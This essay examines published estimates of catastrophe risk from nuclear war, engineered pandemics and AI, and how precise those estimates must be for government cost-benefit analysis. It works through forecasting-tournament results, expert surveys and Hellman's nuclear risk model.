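# Published estimates of nuclear, pandemic and AI catastrophe risk, and how precise they must be for cost-benefit analysis

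## The argument in outline and the terms it needs

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. A nuclear war, a pandemic or a disaster from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be one. Governments routinely use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. Analysts put a money value on a small reduction in each person's risk of dying, add that value up over the population, and compare the total with the cost of the measure. American agencies use this method for road safety and environmental rules. To apply it to a global catastrophe, an analyst needs the probability that the catastrophe will happen. Road-safety analysts can take the probability of a fatal accident from accident statistics, but nobody can look up the probability of a nuclear war.

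Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley use the method anyway in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a 2024 working paper. At the time, Shulman advised the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and Thornley worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. They wrote the paper for a volume on longtermism, a school of thought especially concerned with humanity's distant future. But they argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing, because the deaths of people now alive are reason enough. The measures they have in mind include prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety.

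They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. No event has ever killed that many, so they can't estimate the risk from a long-run frequency. They rely mainly on other people's published estimates, which they call a "point of departure, pending further investigation". They add that these estimates need not be perfectly accurate: "It often suffices that the risks exceed some low value."

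That sentence is easy to agree with and hard to use as it stands. Shulman and Thornley do not say there what the low value is, and "often" leaves room for decisions where clearing it is not enough. Finding the value means going through the whole calculation:

1. Take the baseline risk, which is the probability that a catastrophe happens within the period if nobody adopts the measures.
2. Estimate how far the measures cut that risk, in percentage points (pp). A fall from 1.85% to 1.75% is a cut of 0.1pp.
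3. Turn the cut into lives saved, by multiplying it by the share of people the catastrophe would kill and by the size of the population.
4. Put a money value on those lives, and mark it down for the years that pass before the benefit arrives.
5. Compare the result with what the measures cost.

On cautious assumptions Shulman and Thornley arrive at a benefit of $646 billion, against a cost of less than $400 billion.

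Shulman and Thornley judge that the measures could cut the risk by at least 0.1pp over the decade, and everything from the third step onwards follows from that cut alone. The baseline risk matters because it limits how large the cut can be and affects how believable it looks. Their own baseline is 1.85% for the decade, so a cut of 0.1pp removes a little over one-twentieth of the risk. With a baseline of 0.2%, the same measures would have to remove half of it, and with a baseline of 0.05%, the cut would be impossible.

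### What a probability means for an event without precedent

Researchers can estimate the probability of an asteroid impact largely by counting objects and past impacts. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), an essay on catastrophic risks, explains that astronomers track large objects that pass near the Earth, and that past impacts on the Earth and Moon provide a record. This evidence suggests that a body 10 kilometres across strikes once every 50 to 100 million years.

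Nobody has such a record for a nuclear war that kills billions, or for an AI disaster. A probability for either event is a degree of belief, which measures how strongly the evidence supports expecting it. Shulman and Thornley explain this with a thought experiment. They imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours that differ only in the things we are uncertain about, with each possibility appearing in proportion to how strongly our evidence supports it. If the evidence gives a Democrat a 55% chance of being the next president, a Democrat is the next president in 55% of the worlds. Saying that the measures cut the risk by 0.1pp then means that they prevent a global catastrophe this decade in 1 world in 1,000. This clarifies what the claim means but doesn't provide a way to estimate the proportion.

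Shulman and Thornley name near misses, statistical models and trends as sources of evidence. For a near miss such as the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, an analyst can estimate how often such crises arise and what fraction of them would end in war, though the fraction remains a judgement. Small wars and outbreaks are common and large ones rare, so an analyst using a power-law extrapolation fits a curve to the recorded sizes and extends it past the largest. The result is sensible only if the curve keeps its shape where there are no data. Trends, such as the growth of AI capabilities, can show that a danger is increasing, but deriving a percentage from a trend requires a further argument.

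Experience corrects beliefs about these risks very slowly. If the true risk is 17% a century, about 83 centuries in 100 pass without a catastrophe, and if it is 1.7%, about 98 do. A century without a catastrophe is therefore only weak evidence for the lower figure, even though the higher one is ten times as large.

Some critics conclude that such numbers should stay out of government altogether. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call the practice "pseudo-quantification". They would not let forecasts of rare or unique events guide policy unless the system in question is purely physical, as an asteroid's orbit is. There is some ground between a precise probability and none, however. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) separates hazards with a definite probability, say 1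 in 100,000, from hazards for which regulators know only a range, say from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 40,000. (Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, is the case where nobody can assign a probability at all.)

Shulman and Thornley may need only a range. If its lower end is above the low value, a government can act without settling on a single figure. They give a lower end for nuclear war, writing that it would be "reckless" to put the risk this century below 1%. The critics' objection therefore matters most when it applies to the lower end. Someone who thinks that 10% and 3% are both guesses may still accept "more than 1%", but has no reason to accept the threshold argument if they also think the evidence supports no minimum.

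Shulman and Thornley have a way around this difficulty for pandemics, but not for nuclear war or AI. Pandemics about as damaging as COVID-19 occur roughly once a century, a risk of about 1% a year. Shulman and Thornley argue that the pandemic measures they list pay for themselves if they cut this risk to 0.8%, even if no worse pandemic ever occurs. The once-a-century rate is also rough, because it is based on so few events, but it is at least observed.

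### Catastrophe, existential catastrophe and extinction

Published estimates for the same danger can differ fiftyfold without conflicting, because they refer to different events.

Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, say that an existential catastrophe is usually defined as either the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a good future. If civilisation collapsed and people rebuilt it, even many thousands of years later, the collapse would not count. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Shulman and Thornley use most, puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1% over the next hundred years and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%. These figures suggest that he expects humanity to recover eventually from about 49 in 50 such wars.

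Extinction is a narrower category still. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, in which the median estimate was a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic (one from a pathogen that people have modified or made in a laboratory) would kill at least a billion people before 2100. The median estimate for human extinction from an engineered pandemic was 2%.

Not every existential catastrophe is also a global catastrophe. An AI system could permanently take control of the future away from people and leave most of them alive. Surveys of AI researchers have included this outcome, described as permanent and severe disempowerment, in the same question as extinction. The existential risk from a source can therefore be higher or lower than the risk of mass death from it.

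This matters for a calculation that counts only deaths. Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's existential risk estimates of 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics with his 5% for full-scale nuclear war. They treat the result, 17% over the century, as the chance of at least 5 billion deaths. As they point out, this probably understates the danger from pandemics, since a pandemic could kill billions and humanity could still recover. It may overstate the danger from AI, because they make no deduction for futures in which people lose control but survive.

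The number of deaths that counts as a global catastrophe also varies by source. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, have estimated the chance that the human population falls by at least 10% within five years. That is a little over 800 million deaths, about a sixth of Shulman and Thornley's threshold.

### Annual and cumulative risk

Estimates also cover different lengths of time. The annual risk is the probability that an event happens within one given year. The cumulative risk is the probability that it happens at least once within a longer period. To get from one to the other, start with the chance that nothing happens. If the annual risk is *p* in every year, the chance of getting through *n* years safely is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the cumulative risk *P* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Solving for *p* gives

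annual risk = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)

*Public policy towards catastrophe* (Posner, 2008) reports that the Army Corps of Engineers had put the probability of a flood like the one in New Orleans in 2005 at 0.33% a year. The chance of thirty years without such a flood is 0.9967^30, or about 0.906, which leaves a cumulative risk of 9.4%. A risk that looks negligible to a mayor with a four-year term is therefore almost one in ten over a thirty-year mortgage. The annual risk can be recovered from the thirty-year figure as 1 − 0.906^(1/30), or 0.33%.

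The formula works for decades as well as years. Shulman and Thornley use it to convert 17% a century to 1.85% a decade. Dividing by ten would have given 1.7%. The difference is small here but grows as the probabilities rise.

The assumption that the risk is the same in every period is a more serious problem. Shulman and Thornley doubt it themselves. They write that the most dangerous years for AI and engineered pandemics may be more than a decade away, and that most of the nuclear risk may come from future technology that makes a country doubt whether it could strike back after an attack. On the other hand, people may be better prepared in later decades. They treat these considerations as at least partly cancelling out. That is reasonable as a starting point, but the formula can't be used to check it, because a century figure is compatible with almost any figure for the next ten years, up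 to the century figure itself.

Costs and losses must also cover the same period. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, supposes that a tsunami kills 250,000 people once a century, an average of 2,500 deaths a year. A warning system is well worth its price at that yearly toll. Moving people away from the coast would save more lives, but in most places it would probably cost more than it is worth, because its yearly cost must be compared with 2,500 deaths rather than 250,000.

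### Earlier versions of the argument

Richard Posner, an American federal judge who wrote on law and economics, had made a threshold argument of his own in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Parson's essay, a review of that book, describes the method, which Posner called inverse cost-benefit analysis. It divides what a government spends each year on avoiding a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause, which gives the annual probability that the spending implies. If the best estimate of the real probability is much higher, the government should spend more.

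The method works well for asteroids. Posner put spending at about $4 million a year and the loss from a two-kilometre asteroid, with 1.5 billion dead, at $3 quadrillion. Those figures imply a probability of about 1 in 800 million, while the estimated probability is about 1 in 250,000. Even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, the conclusion would still hold.

The method works less well for bioterrorism. According to Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, a report on a talk Posner gave about the book, he divided $2 billion of yearly research spending by the $1 quadrillion cost of a plague and got an implied probability of 1 in 500,000. He said the real probability was much higher but didn't say by how much. The magazine's writer replied that intelligence work, military operations and ordinary biotechnology also protect against such an attack, and guessed that counting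 them would raise the implied probability to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. That is at least 50 times Posner's figure, and the increase reflects no new information about terrorists.

Parson's deeper objection is that the ratio leaves out what additional money would achieve. If no available measure can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on it is zero, however terrible or likely it is. Shulman and Thornley's second step is meant to answer this objection, because in it they claim that a named list of measures would reduce the risk.

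Parson also describes a case where a rough probability is no use, because the decision depends on which of two tiny estimates is right. Some people feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, might set off a chain reaction that would destroy the Earth. Posner's figures put the collider's net benefit at $400 million before any allowance for this danger. If the annual probability of disaster is 1 in 10 million, the expected loss is about $500 million and the collider should not run. The expected loss falls to $10 million, and the collider should run, if the probability is instead 1 in 500 million, the upper bound from the European laboratory CERN.

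Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, based his main case on the value of all future lives and used asteroid defence as his worked example. He also made an argument closer to Shulman and Thornley's. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) quotes him as justifying $16–32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity were going to die out within a generation. The same article calculates that if 3 quadrillion future lives are counted at $50,000 each, asteroid defence would merit up to $750 trillion a year, more than nine times the world economy. With stakes that large, almost any probability above zero is enough to justify the spending, so the accuracy of the estimates hardly matters unless the analyst counts only the living.

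Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, credits Posner with observing that concern for the present generation and the next is enough to justify some of the work against extinction. Baum adds that nearly all the catastrophes on his list could happen soon, so preventing them benefits people now alive. He also argues that many of the measures have other benefits, such as better public health, that would justify them even to someone who gave no thought to catastrophe.

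## Sources that estimate all three dangers, and how accurate such forecasts have been

Five sources estimate the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI: a 2008 conference survey, a 2022 forecasting tournament, the website Metaculus, a list published in 2024 by the forecasting group Samotsvety, and Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which contains most of his estimates. All five give people's judgments of the evidence, not direct measurements of the risk of a global catastrophe, so it matters who made each estimate and exactly which event they had in mind.

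### How each source made its numbers

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, ran the 2008 survey of conference participants. In his public database of existential risk estimates, Michael Aird (2020) lists the survey's other medians for human extinction before 2100 beside the 2% for engineered pandemics: 5% from superintelligent AI, 1% from nuclear wars, and 19% from all causes together. The participants' median for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) was also 5%. Samotsvety's list, sixteen years later, has no entry for these weapons, so the survey is best read as a record of what worried specialists in 2008.

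Ord's figures are his own judgements of existential risk over the next hundred years. Besides AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, he covers climate change (1 in 1,000) and other human-made dangers (1 in 50). He puts the natural dangers far lower, at 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and supervolcanoes, and 1 in a million for asteroids and comets. His total is about 1 in 6. He got his 10% for AI by assuming a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it does. Aird quotes his warning about all these numbers: "Their purpose is to show the right order of magnitude". If they are only that precise, the 10% for AI could as well be 3% or 30%. The 5% for full-scale nuclear war, which accounts for more than a quarter of Shulman and Thornley's 17%, comes from an interview Ord gave the same year.

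For the much larger 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments) and 89 experts. The tournament ran from June to October. Participants first made forecasts in private, then over four stages discussed them in teams, revised them and wrote out their reasons. The organisers asked about extinction and about catastrophe, which they defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

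It is hard to motivate accurate forecasts about 2100 with money, because few people will care about a payment that far off and nobody could be paid after human extinction. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained how the organisers dealt with this in Rodriguez and Harris's podcast episode *#200* (2024). They set money aside to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030, under a scoring rule designed to make honesty the best strategy. For the long-range questions, they first asked for each person's own estimate, without payment, and then rewarded people for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends this technique, called reciprocal scoring, for such questions. The organisers also gave cash prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful.

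Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* treats this design as a partial answer to the worry that forecasters have no reason to predict a disaster if they could never be rewarded for doing so. Most of the money did reward other things, but the design also meant that forecasters were not paid for the accuracy of their own estimates of extinction and catastrophe, which are the headline figures.

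Metaculus users can revise their forecasts while a question stays open. In 2025 they gave a 33% chance that the human population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100, and a 23% chance that an engineered pathogen would be the cause if it did. Shulman and Thornley multiply the two to get a 7.6% chance of such a fall caused by an engineered pathogen. In 2024, one of Samotsvety's forecasters quoted a Metaculus figure of 5% for the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. Metaculus users also gave an 11% chance of a thermonuclear war before 2070, but that forecast covers any such war, whatever its death toll.

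Samotsvety's forecasters used a much lower threshold, estimating the chance that each danger on a long list would directly kill more than a million people in any one year of the next ten. They gave AI 10% and biological weapons 2.2%. They gave no separate figure for nuclear war, and the closest entry is a third world war, at 12%. The categories overlap by design. If an army fighting a world war used a biological weapon invented by an AI, the event would count under all three. Adding the figures would therefore count some disasters more than once.

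The group also published individual answers, which show how much the combined estimate depends on the method of averaging. One forecaster gave a 40% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths from AI in that case, and a 20% chance otherwise, for an overall estimate of 40%. The other five answers for AI were 35%, 16%, 10%, 2% and 1%. Samotsvety combined the six using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives low answers more weight than a plain average does, and got 9.7%. The plain average is 17%. The choice of average also mattered on Metaculus in July 2019, when the median forecast for human extinction by 2100 was 1% and the mean was 8%, according to Aird.

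The tournament rows in the table give the superforecasters' median first and the experts' second. A dash marks a missing estimate.

| Source | Year of figures | Event | Horizon | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | 2008 | Human extinction | To 2100 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 0.1% | 3% | 10% |
| Tournament | 2022 | Human extinction | To 2100 | 0.074% / 0.55% | 0.01% / – | 0.38% / 3% |
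| Tournament | 2022 | At least 10% of people die within five years | To 2100 | 4% / – | – | 2.13% / 12% |
| Metaculus | 2025 (AI: 2024) | Population falls by at least 10% within five years | To 2100 | – | 7.6% | 5% |
| Samotsvety | 2024 | More than 1 million deaths in one year | Ten years | – (world war: 12%) | 2.2% | 10% |

The survey, Ord's table and the tournament are now dated. The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. About two years of Samotsvety's ten-year forecast period have passed. Only Metaculus offers forecasts that people keep revising. There are newer surveys on nuclear war (2024) and AI (a 2026 expert panel), but each covers only one danger.

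Most rows can't be compared directly because the events differ so much. Samotsvety's threshold is a million deaths, for example, while Shulman and Thornley's is 5 billion. However, forecasters in the tournament and on Metaculus both estimated the chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity within five years, from all causes combined, at some point before 2100. The median superforecaster said 9%, the median expert 20% and the Metaculus community 33%, so the highest estimate is almost four times the lowest.

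The sources also rank the dangers differently. The superforecasters thought extinction was about seven times as likely to come from nuclear war as from an engineered pathogen. Ord thinks an existential catastrophe is thirty times as likely to come from an engineered pandemic as from nuclear war. His category is broader than extinction, but that alone is unlikely to explain the reversed order.

### Why experts and superforecasters stayed apart

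The tournament's experts and superforecasters differed most, in percentage points, on AI. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at 2.13%. The two groups were closest on nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%.

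Months of discussion did little to resolve this disagreement. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, calls this the most puzzling scientific question to come out of the tournament, since participants had exchanged millions of words and had a financial reason to persuade each other. The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' final figure was still eight times the superforecasters'. Karger doesn't attribute all of that shift to discussion. Participants were also seeing news throughout the tournament, and the experts may have become less worried because more people had started paying attention to AI safety.

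The discussion may have been poor, as some participants said in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and then waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. His team had a dozen members, most of them anonymous. Karger remembers unproductive exchanges in which experts said they were basing their forecasts on Ord's book and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence.

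A follow-up project makes this explanation less convincing. The institute brought together 22 people with strong views on AI. The worried group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that by the end they largely understood each other's arguments, yet they hardly changed their estimates. The organisers also looked for questions, answerable by 2030, that might settle the dispute, but the best of these would be expected to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

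Despite their different headline numbers, the two groups gave similar answers to some other questions. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The worried group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. This category was broader than extinction and included the loss of half the population along with a large fall in wellbeing. Much of the dispute was about when the danger would arrive. Timing matters for a cost-benefit analysis that counts only people now alive, because the benefit of acting this decade depends on how much of the danger falls soon.

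Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation, that forecasters may have looked for support for what they already thought. Had they weighed the evidence impartially, they should have converged. Bias of this kind is easier to sustain on questions so distant that nobody will ever show the forecasters to be wrong. In the tournament, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the far future but not about the near future, where they could be embarrassed by being wrong. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run. This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because someone who sincerely expects a slow start and a sudden disaster would make the same pattern of forecasts.

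Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological risks and nuclear war. Karger suggests that people differ in how fragile they think the world is. If he is right, one person's estimates for the three dangers partly reflect the same opinion, and adding them together won't cancel that person's errors.

Neither group was a neutral sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about these risks is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong and the risks weren't real, so those who stayed may have been more worried than superforecasters usually are. Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between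 the two groups' estimates.

### How accurate the forecasts have been so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that experts, on questions in their own fields, were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, too little to distinguish from chance. The experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

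Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The organisers had asked them to forecast AI results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across the four questions, the experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

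The experts' better forecasts of AI progress don't necessarily make them more trustworthy on AI catastrophe, because the superforecasters were more accurate on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, where the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines for capturing carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, where the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less technical progress than the experts did on both the AI and the climate questions, so which group was more accurate depended on how fast each technology advanced.

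The AI results do give the superforecasters one reason to raise their estimates. When the organisers told them to assume that AI with human-level or transformative abilities would arrive by 2070, their forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 more than quadrupled. If progress is faster than they thought, then by their own reasoning the risk is higher. It is unclear how much higher, because a system that can win a mathematics medal may still be unable to do most human jobs or cause an extinction.

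Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. This makes it hard to use such scores to judge estimates of catastrophe, because a rule that always predicts no catastrophe will have a perfect record until one happens.

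Short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about any of the long-range risks, although the researchers had hoped that the most accurate forecasters would agree about them. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower probabilities for catastrophe and extinction from every source, but it is unknown whether that skill carries over to predicting what will happen in 2100.

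Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about which estimate is better. If the risk from AI is spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, the chance of reaching 2030 safely is 98.7% under the experts' estimate of 12% and 99.8% under the superforecasters' estimate of 2.13%, so that outcome would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.01. The tournament questions that resolve in 2030 can show who understands AI progress or nuclear policy better, but they can't show directly whether 2% or 12% was the better estimate.

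In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell as the time horizon lengthened, and it fell faster for borders.

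So some people can forecast some questions 25 years ahead with at least a little skill. Whether this extends to global catastrophes is doubtful. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow changes, with a frequency of between 5% and 25% over 25 years. They left out anything rarer, because questions on which change almost never happens would make it too easy to look skilful. They also list the study's weaknesses, including small samples, a flawed probability scale and a schedule that gave people little time to think.

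As a check, the researchers rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, but it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war before then. The researchers had predicted that an event specialists dismissed and other people took seriously could have this effect. The specialists' good record therefore depends in part on there having been no nuclear war, and nobody knows how close one came to happening.

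### How the wording of a question moves the answer

A more basic doubt is whether the percentages express settled beliefs. The tournament's organisers also put the extinction questions to several hundred members of the public, recruited online. The median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures.

The researchers then asked the same people for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages, and gave them a list of eight or ten unlikely events with their true probabilities. The chance of dying from a lightning strike, for example, is about 1 in 300,000. The median for human extinction dropped from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000, and the median for extinction from AI dropped from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

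Karger leans towards the second answer as the one nearer to what these people believed. He told Rodriguez and Harris that most people rarely deal with probabilities below 1%, and may say "2%" when they mean "hardly ever". He recalls a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. She said she was an optimist and suggested about 15%. But the new format may have pushed people's answers too low. When the researchers removed the smallest numbers from the list, several people chose the smallest one that remained, perhaps to say that the risk was very low without having a particular figure in mind.

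Examples can also push an estimate up. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure, he said, is about 1 in 50,000. The comparison improved her estimate, but this can be checked only because deaths from stings are recorded.

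When Karger described the experiment, nobody had tried the second format on the tournament's experts or superforecasters. They are more used to small probabilities, and many already had firm views when they joined, so the effect on them would probably be weaker, but it would still matter unless it were very much weaker. If changing the format reduced the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of a thousand, a small fraction of the effect on the public, their 0.38% for extinction from AI would become 0.00038%. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that machine learning researchers in an earlier survey also gave answers that were "implausibly sensitive to minor reframings".

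This is a bigger problem for a threshold argument than the gap between experts and superforecasters. Dividing a risk estimate by six or eight may leave it above a low threshold, but dividing it by several hundred thousand would almost certainly take it below any threshold that Shulman and Thornley could use. The experiment doesn't show that the true risk is that small, but it weakens the idea that agreement between many people on "a few per cent" is strong evidence that the risk is at least, say, a tenth of a per cent. They may agree because "a few per cent" is what people say when asked for a small percentage.

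### Estimates that borrow from each other

Agreement between forecasters is also weaker evidence when they have seen one another's estimates. Aird warns that the estimates in his database are unlikely to be very independent, because many of the estimators had probably seen each other's figures or talked at length. Forecasters in the later sources had also seen earlier estimates. Experts in the tournament cited Ord, and the organisers' briefing on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were 5%. Samotsvety's forecasters cited Metaculus in their comments on war, AI and biological weapons.

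This affects one of Karger's arguments. He is not very worried that the tournament attracted unrepresentative experts, because their estimates resemble those in earlier expert surveys. But if the participants knew the results of those surveys, their estimates would probably show some resemblance no matter who took part.

Even dissenting estimates can be reactions to earlier ones, and James Fodor's figures in the database are a direct reply to Ord. He put the existential risk from unaligned AI over the coming century at 0.05%, 200 times lower than Ord's 10%, and the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%. He added that nobody should take his estimates very seriously and that he gave them mainly to show how far he disagreed. Some of the higher estimates come with similar warnings. The AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that 10% of the future's value is at stake if people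 fail to align AI, but said, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number." Readers who see both 10% figures in a list could easily mistake Christiano's for a confirmation of Ord's.

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (2020), Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox compared the methods behind such numbers by their rigour, handling of uncertainty, practicality for researchers with few resources, and usefulness for policy. They found that no method was best for every purpose. They were more critical of how the results are used, finding that researchers on existential risk often repeat figures from poor applications of a method when better ways of producing a figure exist.

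Seth Baum replied the same year in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He went through the ten methods that Beard, Rowe and Fox had evaluated and found that the easier a method is to use, the worse its results tend to be. The five sources here mostly use one of the easiest methods, asking people for a number, though the tournament put much more work into it than the others did. Baum also questioned how often anyone needs to know the probability of a catastrophe. Some decisions depend on it and others would be the same whatever it is, so he wanted analysts to start with the decision.

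Karger similarly advises people who have to pick a figure to run their calculation once with the experts' estimate and once with the superforecasters', and to be suspicious of any conclusion that changes. When the economist Matt Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to study whether the returns to science are good, his results varied a great deal depending on which group's forecasts he used. A conclusion that holds in both runs doesn't depend on which group is right, but both groups' estimates could be too high, so a threshold calculation also needs a run with a figure below the superforecasters'.

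## The probability of nuclear war

Most of the figures in the five broad sources are single numbers that people gave for a whole event. Engineers who assess nuclear power plants instead use probabilistic risk assessment. They break an accident into steps, estimate how often each step leads to the next, and multiply. This can produce a figure for an accident that has never happened, because its early steps have usually happened before. Martin Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* illustrates the method with the supersonic airliner Concorde. The first Concorde crash, in July 2000, began with a burst tyre and a punctured fuel tank. Before then, Concorde's tyres had been failing at least ten times as often as those of other airliners, and more than a tenth of Concorde's tyre failures had punctured a tank.

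### A war that starts like the Cuban crisis

Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, applied the method to nuclear deterrence in 2008, after he had searched for a published estimate of how often deterrence fails and found none. He considered only one route to a war between the United States and Russia, a crisis over Cuba like the one in 1962. He explains his figures in a later course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012):

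1. Something happens that could set off a Cuban crisis. Hellman counts three such events in the fifty years from 1960: the American missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. That makes 6% a year.
2. The event turns into a full crisis. One of the three did, so the chance is 1/3.
3. Someone uses a nuclear weapon during the crisis. Hellman puts this at 10% to 50%.
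4. The fighting grows into a full-scale nuclear war. He again uses 10% to 50%.

The low figures give 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or 0.02% a year. The high figures give 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5% a year.

The top of this range is 25 times the bottom because each of the two escalation steps contributes a factor of five. No crisis has gone that far, so Hellman had to rely on what people in the White House thought at the time. Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1%. Hellman discounted Bundy's figure because Kennedy's advisers didn't know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and gave little thought to the possibility that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. That is a good reason to think 1% was too low, but it doesn't show that Hellman's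 lower bound of 10% is low enough. Using Bundy's figure instead would reduce the bottom of the range to 0.002% a year.

It is also unclear what Kennedy meant by war. If he meant full-scale nuclear war, his odds already include the fourth step, and the range becomes 0.2% to 1%. Hellman mentions this reading and says he kept the factor for that step to avoid seeming alarmist.

The rate of crises is uncertain because it rests on a single crisis. Three initiating events in fifty years, one of which became a crisis, give a rate of one crisis in fifty years, or 2% a year, so the number of initiating events cancels out. Hellman accepts that someone could argue for 1% or 4% a year instead, but the usual 95% confidence interval for one event in fifty years is far wider, from about 0.05% to 11% a year. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, suggest that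 Hellman should have used ranges for the first two steps as well, since a slightly different history could have produced one initiating event or five.

Hellman calls his result a lower bound because it leaves out every other way a nuclear war could start. It is a lower bound only if his figures for the Cuban route are not too high. His later estimate, for a major nuclear war from any cause, is about 1% a year. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compares the danger before the war in Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the danger during it to playing once a year. With one bullet in six chambers, that is about 1.1% a year before the war and 17% a year during it. Three years at 17% would give a 42% chance of disaster. Hellman's figure rose fifteenfold because of one war, so it depends heavily on his reading of current events.

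### False alarms and other routes to war

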